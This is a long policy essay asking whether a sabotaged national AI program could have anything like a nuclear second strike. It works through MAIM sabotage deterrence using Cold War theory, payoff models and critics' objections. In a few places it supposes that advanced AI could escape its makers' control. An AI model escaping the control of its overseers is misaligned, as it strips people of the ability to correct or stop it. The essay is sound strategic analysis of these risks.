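# Whether a sabotaged national AI program has any equivalent of a survivable second strike

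## What a second strike did under nuclear deterrence, and what sabotage of an AI program would do

Nuclear deterrence means trying to prevent a nuclear attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built forces that could survive an attack and then retaliate, such as missiles in underground silos and on submarines. Strategists say such forces give a country a secure second strike, which is the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker after absorbing its best first strike. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two nuclear powers each have a secure second strike against the other.

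Since 2025 some strategists have argued that a standoff like the nuclear one could restrain the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state pursuing it alone to gain a decisive lead would provoke its rivals into sabotaging its AI project. Sabotage here covers any hostile act meant to delay or disable the project, from covert tampering to missile strikes on data centers. In the nuclear case, everyone knew that a state hit first would retaliate with its surviving missiles. It is much less clear what a state could do after a rival disabled its AI program. It might sabotage the attacker's program in return, rebuild its own, or retaliate somewhere outside AI. Whether any of these could replace a surviving missile force depends on what that force did for deterrence.

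### Why having the weapons was not enough

In the 1950s, many commentators thought that hydrogen bombs on both sides had made general war obsolete. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that their reasoning left out a step. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, and had spent years studying how American bomber bases would fare under attack. He criticized, among others, the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would still be a folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers.

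Rovere's example is persuasive only if the ten bombs reach their targets. Wohlstetter assumed that the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb's crater. He still put the chance of one of them surviving the attack at about one in a million. "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it," he wrote, and we can learn very little about that ability by counting weapons before the attack.

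Survival was also only one of six hurdles that he set for a retaliatory force:

1. It has to operate for years in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents.
2. It has to survive the enemy's attack.
3. Someone has to make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons need the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They have to penetrate air and missile defenses.
6. They have to destroy their targets in spite of shelters or evacuation.

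A force that fails at any one of these does not deter, and a remedy for one can make another harder. Submarines are hard to find but also hard to reach with orders. Small missiles are easy to disperse but carry fewer decoys. Dispersing bombers over more bases helps, but each extra base costs the defender more than an extra missile costs the attacker. Wohlstetter estimated that a $16 million missile might destroy a bomber squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for misses, the cost ratio favored the attacker by about ten to one.

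### Two hundred missiles

Suppose a state has 200 missiles, each with a single half-megaton warhead, and an attack destroys 90% of them, leaving 20. Wohlstetter estimated that five such weapons, with an average aiming error of two miles, would kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters. Twenty could do this to four such cities, killing about 1.8 million people. If half of the 20 failed in flight or were intercepted, the rest would still kill 900,000 people in two cities, a catastrophe for the attacker despite its military success.

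Suppose the attack destroys 99.5% of the same force, leaving one missile. It carries a fifth of what Wohlstetter thought was needed against a single city, and at the same failure rate there is an even chance that it never arrives. Raising the share destroyed by less than ten percentage points has cut the retaliation by a factor of twenty.

A defender's last few missiles are the hardest to destroy. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) worked through a duel in which each attacking missile has a 50-50 chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires everything at once and cannot see which shots have hit, cutting 200 missiles to an expected 20 takes about 680 missiles, and going from 20 down to one takes roughly 860 more. Larger forces are also harder to reduce to a given size. By Schelling's figures, leaving the defender with fewer than 100 missiles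 takes a little over 200 shots against a force of 200, more than 800 against a force of 400, and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. He called this model too simple to justify an arms race, but it does explain why larger forces on both sides can be more stable than smaller ones, and why a submarine that nobody can find is so valuable.

Whether twenty missiles would be enough depends on the attacker. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. He also calculated that good blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to do the same damage to a city from five to about 60, so twenty would not be enough for even one city. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether a threat to kill some ten million Russians would suffice, and classed that as small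 damage. Schelling's illustrative minimum was 100 surviving missiles. Whether damage is "unacceptable" is thus a judgment about what a particular government would endure for a particular prize, and no technical calculation can settle it.

### The pressure to go first

A surviving force also affects a state that has no wish to attack but might do so out of fear. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be reasoning the same way.

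One of his models makes the pressure explicit. Give peace a value of 1 and simultaneous attack a value of 0. A successful surprise attack is worth *h* to the side that launches it and −*h* to the side that suffers it. If a state thinks its rival will attack with probability *P*, then waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph* on average, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*. Waiting is the better choice as long as

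*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, the value Schelling used, a state should not strike until it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If most of the rival's forces would survive, the state gains much less from surprise. With *h* at 0.1, it can wait until it is 90% sure that an attack is coming. Strategists call the absence of this pressure to strike first "crisis stability".

This led Schelling to conclusions that sounded perverse at the time. A defense that saves a good part of the retaliatory force may be enough for deterrence, even though an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be discouraging. And a state that doesn't intend to strike first should want its rival's weapons to be safe too, because a rival that fears for its weapons may use them early.

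The historian of science Benjamin Wilson argues in *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019) that survivability and stability, which later writers usually present as a single doctrine, had separate origins. In his account, Schelling adapted the idea of stability from the Keynesian economic models of his youth while he still knew little about what a secure second strike required, and Wohlstetter and others then attached it to basing policies they already favored. If Wilson is right, a surviving force had two separable effects. It deterred deliberate attack, and it made waiting safe. A substitute in the AI case might have only one of these effects.

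### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, who wrote *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguished two ways to discourage an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains, much as a prison sentence deters crime. Deterrence by denial works like a locked door, by making the attack likely to fail. In the wording of the lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), it convinces an adversary that the attack will not succeed at anything near an acceptable cost.

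The two have different weaknesses. According to Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that punishment threatens great damage but that the defender is less likely to carry it out, because doing so may bring an equally terrible reply. Denial threatens less, and the attacker can count on meeting it. Yamashita also gives a rule of thumb from the political scientist Alexander George, on which deterrence tends to hold when

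*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Here *p* is the probability that the defender responds, *C* is the attacker's cost, *R* is the damage it expects to suffer, and *B* is what it gains if the attack succeeds. At even odds of a response, the losses only have to exceed the gain to deter the attack. If the attacker thinks the chance of a response is one in ten, the losses have to be more than nine times the gain. The model is crude, but it shows why even a frightening threat can fail to deter if the attacker doubts the defender's will.

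A secure second strike deters by punishment, because the attacker expects retaliation. It does not stop the attacker's missiles from landing. The silos and submarines do provide some denial, since they prevent the attacker from disarming its victim, and Snyder accepted that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between punishment and denial.

### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They used the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. They want to deter racing, which means pursuing superintelligence alone to gain a decisive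 lead.

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state watching a rival race to build advanced AI. The rival may lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Or it may keep control and gain what they call a strategic monopoly, perhaps by learning to locate nuclear submarines or shoot down incoming missiles. Either outcome threatens the watching state's survival, so it will act, and they think it would not find sabotage especially difficult. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. A government that understands this should expect rivals to disable its project before completion, and so should see little point in racing. They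 therefore regard MAIM as the default condition among AI powers, which needs no treaty to bring it about.

They arrange the means of sabotage on an escalation ladder:

- Espionage, to learn what a rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade the work, so that the finished AI disappoints and its makers may not know why.
- Overt cyberattacks on data centers or the plants that power them.
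- Physical attacks on the same facilities, which the authors think are probably unnecessary.
- Broader hostilities, including attacks on many data centers at once and threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

In Snyder's terms, most of this ladder deters racing by denial. An attack on a data center makes the project fail but leaves the racing state's cities, trade and armed forces untouched. Only the threats against non-AI assets are punishment.

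*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states will have to work to keep the standoff stable. It recommends making the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centers far from cities and using inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services. It favors understandings against fortifying data centers, modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses.

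Hendrycks and colleagues' "Superintelligence Strategy" describes MAIM as adding a shared vulnerability to the nuclear one rather than replacing it. Under both MAD and MAIM, a state holds back because it expects a disabling response, whether or not it has signed an agreement. But the threatened response under MAD follows an attack, while sabotage under MAIM comes before the racing state has attacked anyone, which makes it a first strike in the vocabulary of the 1950s. The closer nuclear precedents, which the paper mentions in passing, are Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling the Chinese nuclear program. Both were plans to stop a rival before it had a force that could retaliate.

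### What an AI program consists of

How much of its AI program a country has left after sabotage depends on which parts the attack reached and whether the country had copies.

| Part | What it is | Can it be copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model | Yes. They are files, and a copy kept elsewhere is as good as the original |
| Code and training data | The software that trains and runs models, and the material they learn from | Yes, though large data sets take longer to move |
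| Compute | The chips, and the time on them, used to train and run models | No. The owner has to buy, build or borrow replacements |
| Power and cooling | Power plants, grid connections and the equipment that keeps chips from overheating | No. Someone has to repair or rebuild them |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers and operators | No, though they can work from more than one place |
| Know-how | What the staff have learned about making training succeed | In part. Written records copy easily, and the rest stays with the people |

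A state can easily copy the results of its past work, such as model weights, but not the things it needs to use them, such as data centers. If it loses its data centers but has a copy of its weights in a vault, it still has its best model but may have nowhere to run it. Covert tampering leaves the chips working, but if it goes unnoticed for long enough, the backups contain it too. Hendrycks and colleagues place the theft of weights on their escalation ladder as covert sabotage, but a thief who copies the weights doesn't remove the original. The owner's lead over the thief shrinks, but its program continues.

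A missile that survives an attack in its silo can hurt the attacker once it has an order and a crew. Surviving model weights need thousands of working chips and a great deal of electricity to be of any use, and even then they do not hurt the attacker. At most, they let the victim restore its program. Restoration could still discourage sabotage if a would-be saboteur concluded that the attack would delay the program too briefly to be worth the risk. That would be deterrence by denial, whereas Wohlstetter's twenty missiles deterred by punishment.

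### Racing and sabotage as two acts to deter

Under MAD, the one act to deter was a nuclear first strike, and each side's surviving force deterred the other from it. A sabotage standoff has two acts to deter, racing and sabotage. MAIM is a proposal for deterring racing. A secure second strike would deter sabotage, if AI programs had anything like one.

Deterring a state from racing is different from deterring it from sabotaging a rival, though the word "deterrence" covers both and the comparison with MAD suggests that a single threat is enough. George's rule of thumb helps to show the difference. For a state considering racing, *p* is the chance that rivals will disable its project, *C* is the money and time it would lose, and *B* is the value of dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss all three at length. For a state considering sabotage, *p* is the chance that the victim will retaliate,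 *R* is how much the retaliation would hurt, and *B* is the benefit of disabling the rival's project. MAIM by itself does not establish the value of *p* or *R* for sabotage.

Suppose two states have advanced AI projects, and the one that is six months behind disables the leader's data centers. The attacker may then hold its own project at a safe level, which would postpone superintelligence and produce the stalemate that MAIM is meant to achieve. Or it may press on and use the leader's setback to win. The attack and the damage look the same to the victim in both cases. Even if a threat of sabotage had kept the leader from racing, that restraint would not have protected its AI program from attack.

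Giving every AI power a reliable means of retaliating against sabotage would protect a state that was racing just as well as one that was not. Under nuclear deterrence, each side's secure second strike deterred the same act, a first strike, and the two reinforced each other. With AI, whatever deters sabotage weakens the threat that is supposed to deter racing, because a state that fears retaliation will hesitate to disable a rival's project even when the rival is close to a monopoly. Someone who cares mainly about preventing a race might therefore prefer that AI programs have no second strike, and MAIM's proponents later defended their proposal without relying on one.

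## The case that a sabotage standoff fails without a second strike

MAIM's critics mostly accept that states will fear a rival's superintelligence, but they doubt that threats of sabotage would produce a stable standoff. Several think the problem is that MAIM lacks nuclear deterrence's second strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND analyst Michael Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither superpower could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires states to be permanently ready to strike first.

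### Seven features of MAD

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, make the most detailed comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They list seven features that together made nuclear retaliation highly likely, and judge that four are missing from MAIM and three are uncertain.

| What made MAD work | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing | AI progress is gradual, and no single step resembles a missile launch |
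| Attacks that the victim can see coming | Missing | Developers could hide or disperse their data centers, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| Clear attribution | Missing | Attackers could imitate another state's code and methods |
| Means of retaliation that survive the first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows which defenses future AI attacks could break |
| Retaliation that succeeds | Uncertain | Sabotage may fail, and its victim can rebuild or move the work elsewhere |
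| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain | Advanced AI may escape its makers' control |
| Mutual understanding of all this | Missing | States do not yet think or act in MAIM's terms |

The table is a little ambiguous because either racing or sabotage could represent the nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney mostly treat racing as the attack and sabotage as the retaliation, so their doubts about retaliation are doubts about whether a state could still stop a racing rival. That is a separate question from what a state could do after losing its own AI program, and the two questions have different answers.

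### Whether the means of retaliation would survive

As Mazarr recounts, he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in an earlier RAND commentary that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to prevent the attack. Finishing first would then work like a disarming strike against a rival, whose hackers and missiles would still exist but might no longer get through.

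A would-be saboteur is in a much worse position than a nuclear power with submarines at sea. The nuclear power can wait until an attack has landed, confirm who launched it, and still retaliate. The saboteur has to act before superintelligence arrives, relying on a forecast of when that will be. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a state that valued going first at 0.9 would strike once it saw more than a 10% chance that its rival was about to. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to watch the other's AI work with something close to paranoia, and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

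A state whose AI program has just been sabotaged can still retaliate, because its missile crews, hackers and agents do not work inside its data centers. The exception is a state whose hackers rely on AI models that ran on the destroyed chips. Wildeford and Delaney's question mark therefore looks too pessimistic for a period in which people still carry out most sabotage, and about right for a later one in which a state's ability to break into systems depends on having the best AI.

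### Whether the return blow would succeed

Surviving hackers do not guarantee a reliable reply. A nuclear warhead that reaches a city will destroy much of it, whereas the effects of sabotage, as Wildeford and Delaney point out, are largely theoretical. A cyberattack alone may not stop an AI project. The owner of a wrecked data center can build another or move the training run, and may in time spread the work over many sites or put it underground. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

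These doubts apply to the first strike as much as to the second. If sabotage rarely works, states don't need a guaranteed way to retaliate against it, but fear of it won't stop them from racing either. The lack of a second strike matters most if sabotage works well against an unsuspecting victim and badly against a prepared one. A state that has just attacked its rival expects a reply, so it can disconnect its networks, check its staff and put its air defenses on alert before the reply comes. Submarines took most of this advantage away from a nuclear attacker, because no amount of preparation would let it find them.

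RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses a simple model that treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other even though both would gain from mutual restraint. In the model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but when the game is played only once, both states sabotage each other.

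Suppose, with invented payoffs, that each state gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do, while a state that sabotages alone gets 4 and leaves its victim with 1. Sabotage is then the better choice whatever the other side does, so both states sabotage and get 2. If each state has a second strike, meaning it can always reply in kind after being sabotaged, neither can get 4. The choice is then between 3 if both hold back and 2 if either sabotages, so both have reason to hold back.

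### Knowing whom to retaliate against

The numbers also depend on the victim knowing who attacked it. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attackers harder to identify, since it could copy another state's coding style and communication patterns, or carry out an attack with no obvious operator.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. This is a fair answer about racing, because a government may give up a project that somebody is likely to sabotage, even if it doesn't know who. But it doesn't help a government that wants to deter the sabotage.

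Mueller's chapter on this second problem, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: making them likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering rivals something that makes restraint more attractive. Covert attacks are a particular problem for the threat of retaliation because, unlike a large missile strike, a cyberattack, an assassination or tampering by an insider might not be obvious.

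If a victim has an even chance of identifying its attacker, and an even chance of retaliating once it has, the attacker faces retaliation one time in four. By George's rule of thumb, the attacker is then deterred only if its expected losses are more than three times its gain. If the victim were certain to identify its attacker, those losses would only have to exceed the gain.

### Stopping and being stopped

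In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. Halting its program would carry "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state would lose the program either way.

If being sabotaged costs a state no more than giving up its program voluntarily, no probability of sabotage short of certainty is enough to deter it from racing. This follows from George's rule when costs are measured relative to giving up voluntarily. The state's own cost *C* is zero because sabotage leaves it no worse off, and the further damage *R* is also zero if the saboteur threatens nothing beyond the program. With no cost to weigh against the prize, the state should keep racing as long as it has any chance of succeeding. Nuclear deterrence never had this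 problem, because a state that attacked could expect to lose cities it would have kept by refraining.

However, a government that decides against racing before it has built anything saves the money it would have spent on data centers. Under MAIM it could also keep running ordinary AI services, which it might lose if a rival bombed its data centers. The threat of sabotage therefore has some force early on. It has much less force against a government that has already paid for the data centers and thinks it is a few months from finishing, especially if it expects a cyberattack that leaves the buildings standing. By then stopping would no longer save that money, and this is also when its rivals most want it to stop.

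One way to restore the difference is to add a punishment, by threatening something the racing state would have kept if it had stopped.

### Delay without denial

David Abecassis thinks MAIM would be pushed in that direction. His essay, MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), appeared under the name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It draws on established deterrence theory, including Mazarr's earlier work, for seven conditions that a successful threat has to meet:

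1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The other side believes that it is able to carry out the threat.
5. The other side believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side would gain, a condition that Abecassis calls potency.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits at all.

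Under MAD, surviving missiles met two of the conditions, although a second strike is not itself one of them. The missiles made retaliation physically possible after an attack, and they made it enormously damaging. Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do either.

He argues that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. Malware that destroys hardware would have to spread across different kinds of chips run by different organizations, and an operator could stop it by turning off the power. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. An attacker would also struggle to hit enough of the targets with missiles and drones, and might hesitate to use them because everyone would see them. In the tabletop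 exercises that Abecassis describes, sabotage slowed both sides but didn't stop either.

He concludes that sabotage can delay a state's project but cannot stop the state from eventually reaching superintelligence. A government that expects permanent dominance if it wins and subjugation if it loses will not give up just because it might arrive late. To deter such a government, its rivals would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, or threaten general hostilities. That would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which he regards as far more likely to escalate.

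This argument has a gap because the effect of a delay depends on the size of the lead, and Abecassis does not compare the two. The point of racing is a decisive lead, which a delay can take away without preventing superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. With a lead of that size, a seven-month setback would put the leader behind, provided the attacker kept working and the victim did not set the attacker back by as much in return. The same attack would achieve little against a two-year lead.

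He concedes that leaders are often averse to risk, so a government might decline to spend a fortune on a project it expected rivals to wreck, even if the average payoff favored trying. But he thinks fear of being dominated could just as easily make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse. Neither tendency is easy to predict for a technology no government has faced before.

### Red lines and visibility

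Other objections concern red lines rather than retaliation. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival has to say what would provoke an attack, and then detect when the rival has done it. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis replies that AI takes over research gradually, so a rival can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. He adds that a decisive advantage may follow very soon after research is automated. He also argues that the proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

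In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents admit. States may be able to overcome these difficulties. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which describes a similar standoff, notes that states could increase both their visibility into rival projects and their capacity for sabotage. Some threats also work without an exact trigger. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney points out that no one has specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is still more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

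### What would remain if each side could retaliate

If every AI power had a secure second strike against sabotage, sabotage would no longer be a low-risk way to overtake a rival. A state could also leave its program somewhat exposed without inviting attack, much as the superpowers left their cities exposed.

A second strike would not answer most of the other objections. The victim would still have to identify its attacker, red lines would still be vague, and secret projects would still be hard to see. The threat of retaliation would not deter an AI that had escaped its makers' control. The equal-cost objection and Abecassis's point about potency would also remain, because both concern what a state stands to lose by racing, and a second strike would raise only what it stands to lose by sabotaging a rival.

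A guaranteed second strike would strengthen one objection to a sabotage standoff. Wildeford and Delaney argue that threats of sabotage lack credibility because the victim might escalate. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government that took this seriously might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A guaranteed second strike would give it more reason to hold back, and a pledge of massive retaliation, which they also raise, would have the same purpose. The critics' complaint that sabotage is too tempting is therefore in tension with their complaint that it is too dangerous to threaten credibly.

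Delaney does not treat this as fatal. In his later review of the debate, he puts the chance that China would expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally at about 70%. If China did expect this, he thinks it 60% likely that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by six months or more. If it also carried out those attacks, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of the outcome that MAIM predicts. The figures are personal judgments, but they show that a prominent critic considers MAIM coherent, though unlikely.

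A surviving force that could retaliate against a rival that already had superintelligence would help more, because the state would not need to sabotage the rival beforehand. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that nuclear weapons will remain such a force. He doubts that AI could guarantee a disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, because that power can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably and keep its command systems off the internet, and because no attacker could test such a strike in advance.

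Among the critics, Mazarr would disperse and harden AI infrastructure and preserve many ways to retaliate, as an analogue of the Cold War's guaranteed retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly propose a more resilient AI industry and the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Both plans would make American AI harder to sabotage, and so would weaken the mutual vulnerability that MAIM relies on. They also depend on what governments believe. Mueller warns that even if a disarming strike is technically infeasible, a government that fears one may attack first to prevent it.

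## The case that sabotage deters without any retaliation

MAIM's defenders reply that a sabotaged program doesn't need a second strike, because the act they want to deter is racing. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAD "is built around nuclear retaliation, whereas MAIM represents AI preemption", and they compare this preemption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They consider it unhelpful to judge MAIM by MAD's assumptions, which they say include rational leaders, a secure second strike and overwhelming arsenals. They add that MAD has worked even when those assumptions did not fully hold.

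### Why a racer would hold back

The argument starts from MAIM's premise that rivals would disable a project rather than let its owner dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise of peaceful use would reassure those rivals, who could exploit lax security at most AI companies or block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A government that expects this does not race, so nobody has to attack it or punish it afterward.

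Deterrence by sabotage doesn't require a force that survives an attack, because a state that is still training its AI has not yet attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis warns that a recursion might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give it months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

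The saboteur can also stay anonymous. Suppose three states each have a 40% chance of disabling a project, and that their chances are independent. The project escapes all three only about 22% of the time, and its owner has reason to hold back without knowing which of them to fear. (Independence is a generous assumption, since a defense that keeps out one state's hackers will often keep out another's.)

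Whether rivals would attack is harder to settle. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the world now regards AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence would probably dismiss it as science fiction. They allow that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself at an accelerating rate. If they are right, the threat may become believable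 only after the recursive self-improvement it was supposed to deter has begun.

Some of the defenders' examples involve retaliation. To show that a vague threat can deter, Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, and that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive one with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks had used a similar example in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), saying that China could attack the American grid but the United States would probably do the same back. These examples support his view that red lines can be vague, but they are cases of deterrence by punishment, so they are poor evidence that a threat works without retaliation behind it.

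### If the racer expects only a delay

A government that expects rivals to stop its project has little reason to start. If it expects them only to delay the project, the length of the delay matters a great deal. Suppose a project needs another 12 months of work and a rival can attack it every four months. If each attack sets the project back one month, it finishes in 15 months. With three-month setbacks it takes three years, and with four-month setbacks it never finishes.

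To stop a determined racer, the saboteur has to keep attacking, and each attack must delay the program by about as much time as passes before the next one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage would stay viable, since each attack may use up a method and the victim will strengthen its defenses. The saboteur could eventually run out of methods.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give another reason to expect only a delay. They prefer deterrence to racing, with reservations, and think it might hold back the most advanced systems for a while, but they find it implausible that it would halt progress permanently. They point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if someone disables the largest data centers, so a state will eventually be able to surpass today's best AI without such data centers.

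### Graduated sabotage

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. This is their reply to the objection that a racing state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or rivals stop it. Even if a state is determined to race no matter what, they argue, other states could respond with increasingly severe sabotage, attaching the heaviest threats to the most dangerous methods. A racer that feared those threats might avoid a recursion and choose a less risky way to develop AI.

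Demanding only that a state avoid a recursion makes deterrence easier, because the state has less to give up. Say its ordinary AI program is worth 10, a successful race would bring the total to 40, and sabotage would leave it with nothing. If its rivals demand that it close the whole program, complying is worth 0, so it should race if it has any chance of success. If they demand only that it avoid a recursion, complying is worth 10, and racing is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 25%. In the interview that Frazier and colleagues published, Hendrycks imagined the superpowers continuing to compete in robotics, AI chips and drones.

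Sabotage alone deters a state from racing only if it threatens the ordinary AI program the state would keep by complying. A covert attack that spoils one training run leaves the data centers and existing models in place, so a state that races and is sabotaged ends up little worse off than if it had complied. Making attacks milder lowers the risk of war but also weakens the state's reason to stop racing.

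Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of graduated sabotage to make the racer spend heavily on hardening even if nobody attacked, which would leave less for research. In their view, if the racer hardened its project, refused inspections and continued despite the milder attacks, other states would have ample confirmation that it was belligerent and could then consider "sober next steps".

Hardening is weak evidence of a bid for dominance, though. Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller recommend making American AI more resilient to steady the competition, and a government that feared sabotage would have reason to harden its data centers whether or not it meant to race. Refusing inspections is somewhat better evidence, but a state may refuse just to protect sensitive information.

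Hendrycks and Khoja do not specify the next steps either. A state that climbed to the top of the original escalation ladder and threatened assets outside AI would be relying on punishment, which the preemption argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt it would come to this, because they do not believe a state would pursue dominance at all costs if it foresaw such a response.

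### Buying some years

Hendrycks and Khoja set a modest standard of success for MAIM. They credit MAD with helping to prevent nuclear war throughout this century and much of the last, but they hope MAIM will forestall destabilizing projects only "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify. By then, states might be able to confirm where AI chips are and use AI to help inspect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will not hurry to build these tools without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage provides one. The threat also makes an agreement easier to accept, since a wary state will not promise to halt its own work unless it can detect and stop a cheating rival.

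The value of the extra years depends on how breakout time changes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* defines breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals have to detect a violation and respond within that time. Countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centers or chip factories. But once AI can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even with little compute. States might then have to delete their most capable systems and revert to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to verify that a rival had done so. An inspection system would therefore be easier to set up before AI reaches that point, and the extra years would achieve much less if governments didn't use them to set one up.

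Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack early whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* partly supports them. It rates the risk of war as high both in a standoff based on sabotage and in a race led by the US government. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as medium in the standoff and high in the race.

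### Where deterrence could become unstable

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with racing, a comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja think critics neglect. They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, then revise them. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| What happens | Value to a state, according to advocates of racing | Value after the revisions |
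|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 |

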